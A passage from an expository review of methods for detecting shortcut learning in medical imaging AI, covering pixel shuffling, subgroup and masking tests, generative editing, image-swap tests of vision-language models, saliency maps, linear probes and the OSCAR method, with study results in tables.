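Many developers have no outside images at all. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate the outside score without them. They assumed that reliable signs of disease lie in the arrangement of an image, such as the outline of the heart, while a scanner leaves its trace in the overall mix of light and dark pixels. They therefore shuffled the pixels of every image at random, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the mix, and trained a second network on the scrambled images. If the mix holds no clue to the label, this network should score 0.5. They counted anything above that as bias and subtracted it:

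estimated outside AUC = AUC on familiar images − AUC on shuffled images + 0.5

The study's 13 datasets also included CT scans, electrical recordings of the heart (ECGs), lung sounds and hospital discharge notes. These are some of the AUCs.

| Training data | Familiar images | Shuffled images | Estimated outside | Measured outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
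| X-rays, CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs, two heart conditions | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the score on familiar data was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The estimate's typical error was larger, about 0.05, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. For CheXpert, the score on familiar data was more accurate than the estimate.

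The ECG result shows a weakness in the formula. The shuffled recordings alone gave an AUC of 0.88, so the subtraction attributed almost none of the ordinary network's performance to real signs of heart disease, yet that network scored 0.70 on recordings from elsewhere. A network trained on shuffled ECGs still scored 0.60 on those new recordings, so some of the supposed bias carried over. The formula also attributes to the shortcut all the performance that the shortcut could explain, but a network can learn the shortcut and the disease together, as Palepu and Beam's did with their planted symbols. A low estimate is a good reason to distrust a dataset, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks competence.

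Shuffling also misses any shortcut that changes only the arrangement of an image, such as a metal letter in a different corner, and it gives a false positive for bias when a disease changes the overall brightness. Ong Ly and colleagues suggested that people who know the task could use another transformation instead, such as hiding the lungs.

They also tested whether pooling data from different hospitals removes the problem. A network trained on shuffled images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert together still had an AUC of 0.61. The researchers suspected that a network may identify the source of an image and then apply the clues that work for that source, much as Zech and colleagues' pooled pneumonia model did.

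### Comparing groups of patients

Subgroup testing splits the test images by the suspected shortcut. It revealed the gap in model performance between collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain, but only after someone had suspected the drains and labelled them. Labelling need not require experience with medical images. The two students who labelled drains for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had none and learned what drains look like from two publications. They continued until they had 300 X-rays showing both a drain and a collapse. The same team mentioned preliminary signs of a similar problem in mammograms, with the text naming the view as the shortcut.

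The meaning of the result depends on which groups a researcher compares. The Munich test was more informative than a comparison of collapses with and without a drain because it also included patients with a drain and no collapse. Testing a model only on patients without drains, such as the Munich emergency patients, instead measures how well it already detects collapses without the shortcut.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues list three ways to look for subgroups when nobody knows which ones to compare. An expert can list and label possible subgroups, someone can look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, or a program can cluster the images by their features. Clustering worked for Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, but a person still had to look at the clusters to see that drains distinguished them.

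Clustering can work only if the network's features separate the relevant groups. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues plotted their network's features in two dimensions. Collapsed lungs with and without drains largely overlapped on this map, although the AUCs for the two groups on CheXpert differed by 0.08. A clustering program might not have separated the two groups, but one working on the full set of features could do better, because a two-dimensional map discards most of the detail. A cluster with many errors may also have nothing to do with a shortcut. It might contain the smallest collapses, which are hard for any model to detect.

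### Hiding the disease

In a masking test, researchers cover the part of the image where the disease should appear and check whether the model can still tell sick patients from healthy ones. They have to know where to look for the disease, but they don't have to guess the shortcut. Bissoto and colleagues hid skin lesions this way, but they tested only networks that had also been trained on masked images, so their results don't show how much a classifier trained on unmasked images uses the surrounding skin.

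Sourget and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers as well. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, with lung outlines drawn by a program, and made five versions of each image:

- the complete X-ray
- the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the lungs blacked out with a rectangle
- only the lungs visible, along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs visible

They trained networks on each version to recognise five findings and tested every network on all five versions.

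Networks trained and tested on images without the lungs did well. Even when a rectangle covering much of the chest was removed, the lowest AUC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image must have contained predictive information beyond those three facts.

The networks trained on complete X-rays are more relevant to clinical use. For all five findings, they did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. When the researchers kept only the area inside the lung outlines, some AUCs were near or below chance, including those for pneumonia and for fluid around the lungs.

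These networks could use information outside the lung outlines, but some of it may have been legitimate, because the heart lies between the lungs and fluid collects around their edges. Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the masks step by step. For most findings, the largest fall in AUC came only when the mask covered most of the image, and the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the mask covered all of it.

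A radiology resident also read 75 of the images. In those without lungs, the resident spotted two of 35 findings. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible in the image. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single reader with little practice on masked images, but it suggests that the networks used clues that doctors do not.

The poor scores with only the lungs visible are harder to interpret. Networks are not ordinarily trained on images of lungs against a black background, so a network might fail on such an image even if it can assess the lungs in a complete one. Masking therefore gives better evidence of a shortcut than of missing competence.

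#### A shortcut that masking did not find

The second half of the study used the Chákṣu collection, 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye taken with three kinds of camera. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the size of its central hollow (the cup) with that of the whole disc.

| Version used for training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
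|---|---|
| Complete photograph | 0.68 |
| Disc hidden along its outline | 0.58 |
| Disc hidden with a rectangle | 0.44 |
| Only the disc visible | 0.78 |
| Only the rectangle around the disc visible | 0.64 |

These scores gave no sign of a shortcut. The networks did poorly without the disc and best with the disc alone, as one would hope. (Masking does not always give this result for glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks did well with the disc hidden.)

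The researchers then checked whether the networks were responding to the size of the disc, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. They tested the networks trained on the disc alone after slightly enlarging the visible area in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones. Even the smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to 1.0, which means the size difference was enough for the networks to separate the two groups perfectly.

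Hiding the disc could not have exposed this shortcut, because it removes the disc's size along with the legitimate evidence. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could do worse for some groups of patients. However, enlarging the visible area uncovers a thin ring of retina that these networks had not seen in training, and they may have responded to the ring instead of the size. The researchers also did not repeat the test on networks trained on complete photographs.

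### Changing one thing in the image

Masking removes a large area at once, but researchers who suspect a particular mark can change only that mark. Winkler and colleagues did this by adding scale bars to photographs of moles.

Software can also remove marks from whole collections of X-rays. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) built a program that erases text and fills in the gaps. It removed all the text from 88.5% of the test images and left some or all of it in 2.7%. Another 8.9% had no text. In about 0.5% of images, the program painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing.

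The researchers used the program to test networks that identify whether an X-ray passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when they erased the text. Networks trained on images without text did well on images with and without it. The chest therefore contains enough information for the task. The test doesn't show whether the first network had learned any of that information without using it.

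#### Editing with a generative model

Adding a disease to an X-ray is harder than erasing a label. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that takes a real X-ray and a short instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass", and returns an X-ray of the same patient with that finding. The tool combines RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, with an existing program for altering images. It adds random noise to the original, then removes it in steps guided by the instruction. The amount of noise controls how much of the original can change.

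Cooke and colleagues looked for shortcuts based on other diseases rather than on objects such as rulers or drains. They suspected that classifiers trained to recognise many diseases at once use one disease as a sign of another, because sick patients often have several.

The researchers first had two radiology readers examine 800 edited images without knowing the editing instructions. The readers judged 93% of the images realistic. For six of the eight conditions, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of the images. It was visible in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped both from the later tests.

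The edits also had side effects. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images that were supposed to show only oedema (fluid in the lungs), and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions. The link with oedema makes medical sense, since heart failure often causes oedema. A classifier is not using a shortcut if it raises its score for an enlarged heart when the heart in the image is actually larger.

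The researchers then edited normal X-rays and gave both versions to four existing classifiers. To compare classifiers with different scales, they converted each score to its percentile among that classifier's scores for the whole collection. In all four, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Adding a lung mass raised the median score for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points in Ark+, the classifier least affected overall. In ELIXR-B, the scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 points.

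The extra enlarged hearts probably do not explain shifts this large. Outside the oedema images, they appeared in at most half of the images, and real changes in a minority of images should have little effect on a median. But Cooke and colleagues acknowledged that an edit may leave traces that no reader can see, and a classifier might respond to those.

These classifiers seem to have detected more than illness in general. ELIXR-B had not trained on the NIH collection but still had an AUC of 0.876 there for fluid around the lungs. It performed well at the intended task despite the large shifts in its scores, although other shortcuts could explain part of that success.

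#### Retraining on edited images

Cooke and colleagues next trained a new classifier on 136,000 synthetic X-rays and real X-rays from 20,000 NIH patients. They compared it with a public classifier trained only on real NIH images. These are the AUCs on PadChest, which neither classifier had used, and on NIH images held out from the new classifier's training. The public classifier was trained on a different split of the NIH collection, which may have included some of these test images, so its NIH scores are probably too high.

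| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with synthetic images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

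Most gains at the Spanish hospital were small, except for hernia, and the score for lung masses fell slightly. The cause of the gains is uncertain. RoentGen was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so its images brought in information from another hospital. The new classifier also differed from the public one in more than the use of synthetic images, and those other training differences may have contributed.

When the researchers repeated the editing test, the new classifier's scores for the other diseases rose much less. But the repair introduced a new shortcut, as did the patches that Le and colleagues pasted beside melanomas. The classifier now tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, because each edited image was meant to show a single disease.

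Cooke and colleagues describe another editing tool, RadEdit, which confines each change to an area that a person has marked. That should prevent unwanted changes to the heart, but somebody has to mark every image. None of this work tested whether the four classifiers that failed had retained competence, because Cooke and colleagues trained a new classifier instead of lightly retuning those four.

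### Models that answer questions and write reports

Newer systems take an image and a written question and reply in words. They can learn shortcuts from the question as well as from the image, and the simplest test for this is to remove the image.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with and without the images. Without them, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions, but from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal* questions. Some of these questions can be answered from the patient's history, so a good score without the image isn't always a sign of a shortcut.

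The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, scored 46.3% with the images and 3.4% without, because it usually refused to answer when there was no image. Refusals count as errors on this test, so GPT-4o had the lowest score without images even though it behaved most sensibly.

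To find out where GPT-5's extra correct answers came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When they replaced all four, its score without images fell to 20.0%, the score expected from guessing. Its advantage over guessing must have depended on the original set of options, perhaps because the published questions were in its training data. With images, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, since irrelevant options are easier to rule out when the image is available.

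In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they took as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers. But GPT-5 still chose the new answer about half the time, which is evidence that it did use the image, if unreliably. A model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answers. The replacement images may also have been harder to read, as the researchers acknowledged.

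#### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Removing an image may not show how a model behaves when it has one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. When the model Gemma-4-26B was shown a photograph of a cat and asked about a chest finding, it usually declined to answer because there was no chest. We can learn little from those refusals about how it reads an X-ray.

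The study's main test kept the question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A model that read X-rays perfectly would keep all its answers after a same-answer swap and change all of them after an opposite-answer swap. The study used 2,548 yes-or-no questions in all, and made the swaps on those that asked whether a finding was present.

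| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers kept, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. When the image changed, Mistral changed its answers about as often whether or not the correct answer had changed, so its answers depended on the image but did not track the finding. The other three models used the image, but when it changed in a way that made their correct answers wrong, they kept about half of those answers.

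Accuracy alone would have hidden much of the models' reliance on shortcuts. A language model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, a higher score than two of the models that received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes". In a separate test on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

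LLaVA-Med's behaviour fits "always say yes" perfectly, but that task is too trivial to count as a wrong goal under Shah and colleagues' requirements. The test also doesn't show whether light retuning could make the model use the X-ray. The three models whose answers followed the swaps show some evidence of competence. But a new patient's X-ray also differs in scanner, tubes and posture, so a model could track the correct answer by using a shortcut in the image. These models still tracked the correct answer when Lotfinia and colleagues used only replacements taken from the same view as the original, so differences in view can't explain the result.

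#### Covering the finding

Covering selected areas of an X-ray can show which parts a model relies on, which swapping the whole image cannot. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) used this method to test eight models that write radiology reports. They used two image collections in which boxes mark the location of each disease, and looked for two kinds of error. In a *direct shortcut*, the model still reports a disease after the researchers cover the visible evidence for it. In a *contextual shortcut*, the model becomes worse at detecting a visible disease when they cover other diseases nearby.

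Both errors varied widely in frequency across models and datasets, and the models with the best reports did not always rely most on the right part of the image. A direct shortcut is fairly strong evidence that the model did not need the diseased area, provided the box covered all of it. A contextual shortcut is more ambiguous, because radiologists also use one finding to interpret another.

Training can increase accuracy while making a model less dependent on the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes medical models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The version trained with images had the highest accuracy, 58.8%, but the lowest scores for sensitivity to the image and reliance on it. A version trained only on text did worse on one set of pathology questions when it had the correct image.

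### What each test requires and can show

| Method | What the tester must know or have | What it found | What it can show about goal or competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| External testing | Labelled images from another hospital | Large falls in the scores of X-ray models | A fall fits either failure; a good score supports competence if the hospitals share no shortcut |
| Shuffling pixels | No particular shortcut, but disease must have little effect on the mix of pixels | Clues to the label in scrambled X-rays, CT scans and ECGs | Neither; it shows what a network could exploit |
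| Subgroup testing | The shortcut, with labels for it in sick and healthy patients | CheXNet's reliance on chest drains | Whether scores follow the shortcut, and how well the model does without it |
| Automatic subgroup discovery | No particular shortcut, but a person must interpret the groups | Undrained collapses among the errors | Neither, until someone tests the group it finds |
| Masking | Where the disease appears | Chest findings predicted without the lungs | Use of other regions; a good score from the diseased region alone suggests competence |
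| Adding or removing a mark | The suspected mark | Effects of ink, scale bars, planted symbols and text | How strongly scores follow the mark, and competence already in use without it |
| Generative editing | The suspected feature, and readers to check the edits | Scores for one disease rising when the tool added another | The same, if the edit changes nothing else |
| Removing the image | Questions that require the image | Correct answers without any image | Use of clues in the text, but not the ability to read images |
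| Swapping images | The correct answer for each replacement | Models that ignored the X-ray or followed it only partly | Some competence if answers follow the finding, unless another clue in the image explains it |
| Covering a finding | The location of each finding | Reports of diseases that were no longer visible | Whether the model needed the visible evidence, but not whether it could learn to use it |

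## Did looking inside the models reveal shortcuts?

In controlled tests, methods that look inside a network have been better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at revealing an unsuspected one. They might still help where many tests of a model's outputs can't, because those tests work only once someone suspects a shortcut. For example, a researcher who hadn't thought of rulers might notice one on a heat map, much as saliency maps drew attention to the letters and image edges that the COVID-19 detectors used.

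### How a heat map is made

Many saliency maps descend from class activation mapping, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a set of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture one feature appears. In the simplest networks, the average of each grid is one of the features that the final layer weights and adds up. Let A_k(i, j) be the strength of feature k in one cell, w_k its weight for the disease, and Z the number of cells. Leaving out a constant,

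score = sum over k of w_k × (average of A_k over all Z cells)

The order of addition doesn't matter, so one can add up the features within each cell first:

map(i, j) = sum over k of w_k × A_k(i, j)

The score is then the average of the map, and each cell's value is its contribution.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks with more complicated final layers. They replaced the weight w_k with a gradient, which measures how much the score would change if feature k became slightly stronger, averaged over the cells:

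α_k = average over all cells of ∂score / ∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = the larger of 0 and the sum over k of α_k × A_k(i, j)

A program then enlarges the map and lays it over the picture.

With the first method, a shortcut at one spot is easier to see than one spread over the image. Suppose the grid has 14 by 14 cells, as in the network VGG, and a ruler in one cell raises the score by 2. Since the score is the average of 196 cells, that cell must gain 392, so it stands out on the map. If faint scanner noise across the whole image raises the score by the same amount, every cell gains 2 and no part of the map stands out.

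Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so a map for "malignant" omits anything that lowers the melanoma score. A sticking plaster that led a network to classify a lesion as benign might appear only on the map for "benign". A map also shows which region the network used, but not which feature of that region. A glaucoma network that relied on the size of the optic disc would produce a map highlighting the disc, and so would a competent network.

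### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The planted signal was a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background that appeared only with one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

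The researchers first confirmed that each network relied on its signal. They added the signal to pictures the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as faulty only if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class linked to the signal. They counted a network as normal only if fewer than 10% switched.

They then compared four kinds of saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and they treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for hand X-rays.

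| Network and image | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag, image has a tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Ignores the tag, image has a tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Relies on blur, image has blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The first row is less impressive when compared with the second, because the maps highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it, with similarity only 0.09 to 0.21 lower. Someone looking at a single network's map would find it hard to tell whether that network used the tag. The maps did badly on blur, but that result is less certain because another table in the paper's appendix, apparently for the same comparison, gives much higher scores (0.49 to 0.92).

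A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. On those images, the maps from faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The lower figures mean the maps differed, but a user couldn't infer the tag from that difference, and maps from two normal networks might differ too.

Similarity scores don't measure how often people catch a faulty model, so Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine learning model. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating for faulty classifiers was 4 without any explanation and 3 with a saliency map. Warning people about possible shortcuts did not change either median.

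Only TCAV led people who had been warned to reject the faulty classifiers, with a median rating of 2. In TCAV, the user collects examples of a suspected concept, such as hospital tags, and a program measures how strongly the network's output responds to it. People who had not been warned gave a median rating of 3 with TCAV too. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with dog images, but the study did not test them.

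Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) were more optimistic about some methods in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays, after adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. The test images had the same marks in the same proportions, so the AUC could not reveal reliance on the marks. The AUC rose with the share of marked images and was almost perfect at 100%.

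Their main measure was the share of the mark's pixels that fell within the top 10% of pixels on the saliency map. They calculated it only for images where adding or removing the mark reversed the network's answer, so they knew the mark mattered. Each test used at most 100 images. A good saliency method should score high on these images, and low when the training images had no marks.

Two of the six methods came closest to this. SHAP, which hides groups of neighbouring pixels in many combinations and measures the effect on the output, was very good at finding tags but struggled with the thin lines. The other, Attri-Net, is a classifier that first maps the evidence for each disease and then bases its answer on that map alone, so the explanation is part of the decision. It had the most balanced results and was the only method to show the lines in a form people could interpret. Sun and colleagues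 concluded that both methods could reliably identify faulty behaviour, but they left tests with human users to later work.

Guided backpropagation did best at finding known tags in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment but did poorly in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The results are compatible, because Sun and colleagues found that it highlighted the marks to a similar degree whether or not the network relied on them. A method that highlights every tag will find all the tags that matter, but its maps reveal little about which ones the network uses. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that maps of this type barely depend on a network's later layers, where much of the decision is made.

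### Probing the layers

A *linear probe* looks for information in a network's activations instead of in the picture. The researcher freezes the network, runs images through it and records the activations h at one layer. They then fit a simple classifier to those numbers:

probability = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and only w and b change during fitting. If the probe predicts the scanner well, the layer contains information about the scanner that a weighted sum can extract.

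Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, looked for the layers of a network where a shortcut appears. They used *prediction depth*, the number of layers the network needs to reach its final answer, on the theory that it should need fewer when it can use an easy shortcut. They found that a shortcut's visual complexity was related both to the depth at which it appeared and to how much the network relied on it. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that the researchers had tested the method only on planted shortcuts, and that it always requires a dataset without the shortcut for comparison.

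In a follow-up, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) examined the depth more closely. They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in CheXpert X-rays after marking every positive image with faint noise, a small square in a fixed place, or a square in a random place. They then attached probes for the disease label at several depths and measured how far each probe's output was from 0.5, which they called its confidence.

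All the networks trained with a shortcut were more confident than one trained on clean images. When the shortcut was noise, the extra confidence appeared in the earliest layers, but when it was squares, the difference became large only in the later ones. This makes sense if a network can detect a texture in its earliest layers but needs several layers to detect a shape.

These networks also performed an alternative task, detecting the marks, about as well as possible. On test images where the marks were equally common in both groups, the network trained with noise found every collapsed lung that had the noise and none that lacked it. The results were the same for the network trained with the fixed square.

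### Real drains and real scanners

Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MedCLIP, using naturally occurring shortcuts. They attached 17 probes to its frozen image network, one after each of 16 blocks and one at the end. They expected chest drains to appear late in the network, like the squares, and scanner differences to appear early, like the noise.

For collapsed lungs in the NIH collection, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapse but stayed below 0.25 for those without. Among patients without a collapse, confidence was higher for those with a drain. The researchers took this late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut.

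A competent network could produce similar curves, since recognising a collapsed lung probably also takes many layers. Only the difference between patients with and without a drain is evidence about the shortcut, and the confidence measure doesn't distinguish between leaning towards a collapse and leaning away from one. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both count as a confidence of 0.3, so the extra confidence could mean that the probe was surer these patients were healthy. The drain labels for patients without a collapse were also the unreliable ones that a network had assigned.

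The scanner test used PadChest images from two manufacturers, ImagingDynamics and Philips. For an enlarged heart, the curves showed no sign of a shortcut. For a collapsed lung, confidence jumped at the third block, as the researchers had expected for scanner noise. The training data fit this explanation. By the study's counts, a model given only the manufacturer would have had an AUC of about 0.69 for a collapsed lung but only 0.51 for an enlarged heart.

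The test set had just four ImagingDynamics images with a collapsed lung, too few to plot a reliable curve. Images from those scanners also have an "R" in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether the probes had responded to noise or to this localised mark. No version of MedCLIP was known to be free of these shortcuts, so they also lacked a clean network for comparison, which Boland and colleagues had.

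MedCLIP's image network was not trained on PadChest, so only the probes could have learned that collapsed lungs were more common in one manufacturer's images. An early rise would therefore show that the network's features contain traces of the scanner, but not that MedCLIP uses those traces for its own answers.

### What a network encodes and what it uses

This distinction is especially important for patients' race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from other hospitals.

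The researchers could not find the source of the signal. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps highlighted, the AUC fell but remained at least 0.67, which is consistent with a signal spread over the whole image.

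The result may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race much less accurately. The race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their results show that X-rays contain information about race. A network trained to find pneumonia might discard that information. If a probe can predict race from its features, the network has kept the information, but its diagnoses may still not depend on it.

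### Changing how much the network encodes

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) tested for dependence by varying how much information a network kept. The first networks were trained to detect fluid around the lungs in NIH X-rays. A new final layer, using only the features of those networks, could estimate a patient's age with an average error of 11.9 years. The error was 13.6 years when guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained to estimate age, so the features contained some information about age.

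They then added a second output that predicted age from the same features and, during training, multiplied its corrections by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushed the network to keep more information about age, and a negative one pushed it to remove it. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings and measured how much each network's rates of correct and false alarms varied with patients' age. If age were a harmful shortcut, networks that encoded less of it should be fairer.

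The researchers repeated the test after removing some training images to strengthen or weaken the link between age and disease in the remaining data. A negative correlation in the last column means networks with less information about age were fairer.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Average AUC | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
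| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Link removed | Balanced | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The test responded as it should to a shortcut of known strength. It also showed how little a probe alone can reveal, because networks that encoded age about equally well used it very differently. Among networks that could estimate age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data varied in performance by an average of 1.6% per decade of age, and those trained with the strengthened link by 47%.

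Brown and colleagues also found that race affected the fairness of networks detecting an enlarged heart in CheXpert (correlation 0.469). In this case, some networks were fairer than the original and no less accurate.

The test result was different for acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness, and the researchers concluded that a shortcut did not seem to be the cause. That conclusion is fragile, because the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.07), not far from the −0.224 (p = 0.016) that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays.

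The method suits attributes such as age because it doesn't assume that using them is always wrong. Older patients are more likely to have some diseases, so Brown and colleagues counted an attribute as a shortcut only if using it made the network less fair without considerably improving its performance. The test requires training many networks, so it suits developers better than hospitals buying a model.

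### Comparing where three networks look

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that turns saliency maps into a statistical test, so nobody has to spot the shortcut by eye. OSCAR compares the network under test with two others, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex.

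For each network, a program divides every saliency map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then adjusts the tested network's and the sex network's rankings by removing whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict. The correlation between the two remainders measures how similar the tested network's ranking is to the sex network's, beyond what the task itself explains.

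In the X-ray experiment, the models had to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images. The researchers created the shortcut by selecting 4,975 women with fluid and 4,975 men without, but only 25 women without fluid and 25 men with it. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design, ResNet50, and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, InceptionV3. As the researchers added more of these exceptions to the training data, the correlations fell towards zero and accuracy in the worst-performing group rose.

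A probe would have been much less informative. It predicted a patient's sex from ResNet50's features with an AUC of 0.924 when the network was trained on skewed data and 0.909 when it was trained on balanced data, although only the first network had a strong shortcut. The difference was larger for InceptionV3 (0.877 and 0.758), so the probe did detect some of the change.

The correlations are high partly because the maps are simple. For images of this size, ResNet50's final grid has only 7 by 7 cells, and enlarging it gives neighbouring regions similar values. OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, so it overstates the evidence. The method also needs images that line up with one another and a balanced network that does not rely heavily on the shortcut.

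Achara and colleagues then tried to repair the networks by turning down the regions linked to sex. On the blond-hair task in CelebA's celebrity photographs, ResNet50's accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. With X-rays it rose only from 26% to 30%, and InceptionV3's accuracy fell slightly. The repair probably helped less on X-rays because the signs of sex were spread across the chest, leaving no small region to turn down.

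### Could any of these methods find hidden competence?

Of the two imaginary networks that follow the ruler, only A has features that represent the lesion. A saliency map could highlight the ruler in both networks, a probe could detect rulers from the features of both, and OSCAR could show that both attend to the same regions as a ruler detector. None of these results would show which network could have recognised melanoma.

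The repair of the celebrity networks comes closer to showing that a network already had the ability it needed. Achara and colleagues did not retrain the network's features or its final layer, so its ability to recognise blond hair in the worst group must have come largely from features it already had. The small gain on X-rays is much weaker evidence that those networks lacked the ability, because the repair may have failed to separate the disease from the signs of sex. Brown and colleagues' networks kept most of their accuracy with less information about age, but each was newly trained, so this shows what a network could learn from the training images rather than what the original network had learned.

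A probe can directly address whether a network has the wrong goal or lacks competence if it is trained to detect the disease instead of the shortcut. At the last layer, this is essentially last-layer retraining, and at earlier layers it resembles Hameed and colleagues' search on skin lesions. A network can encode information without using it, which makes a probe poor evidence of a shortcut. That is an advantage when probing for the disease, because hidden competence is what a network encodes but doesn't use.

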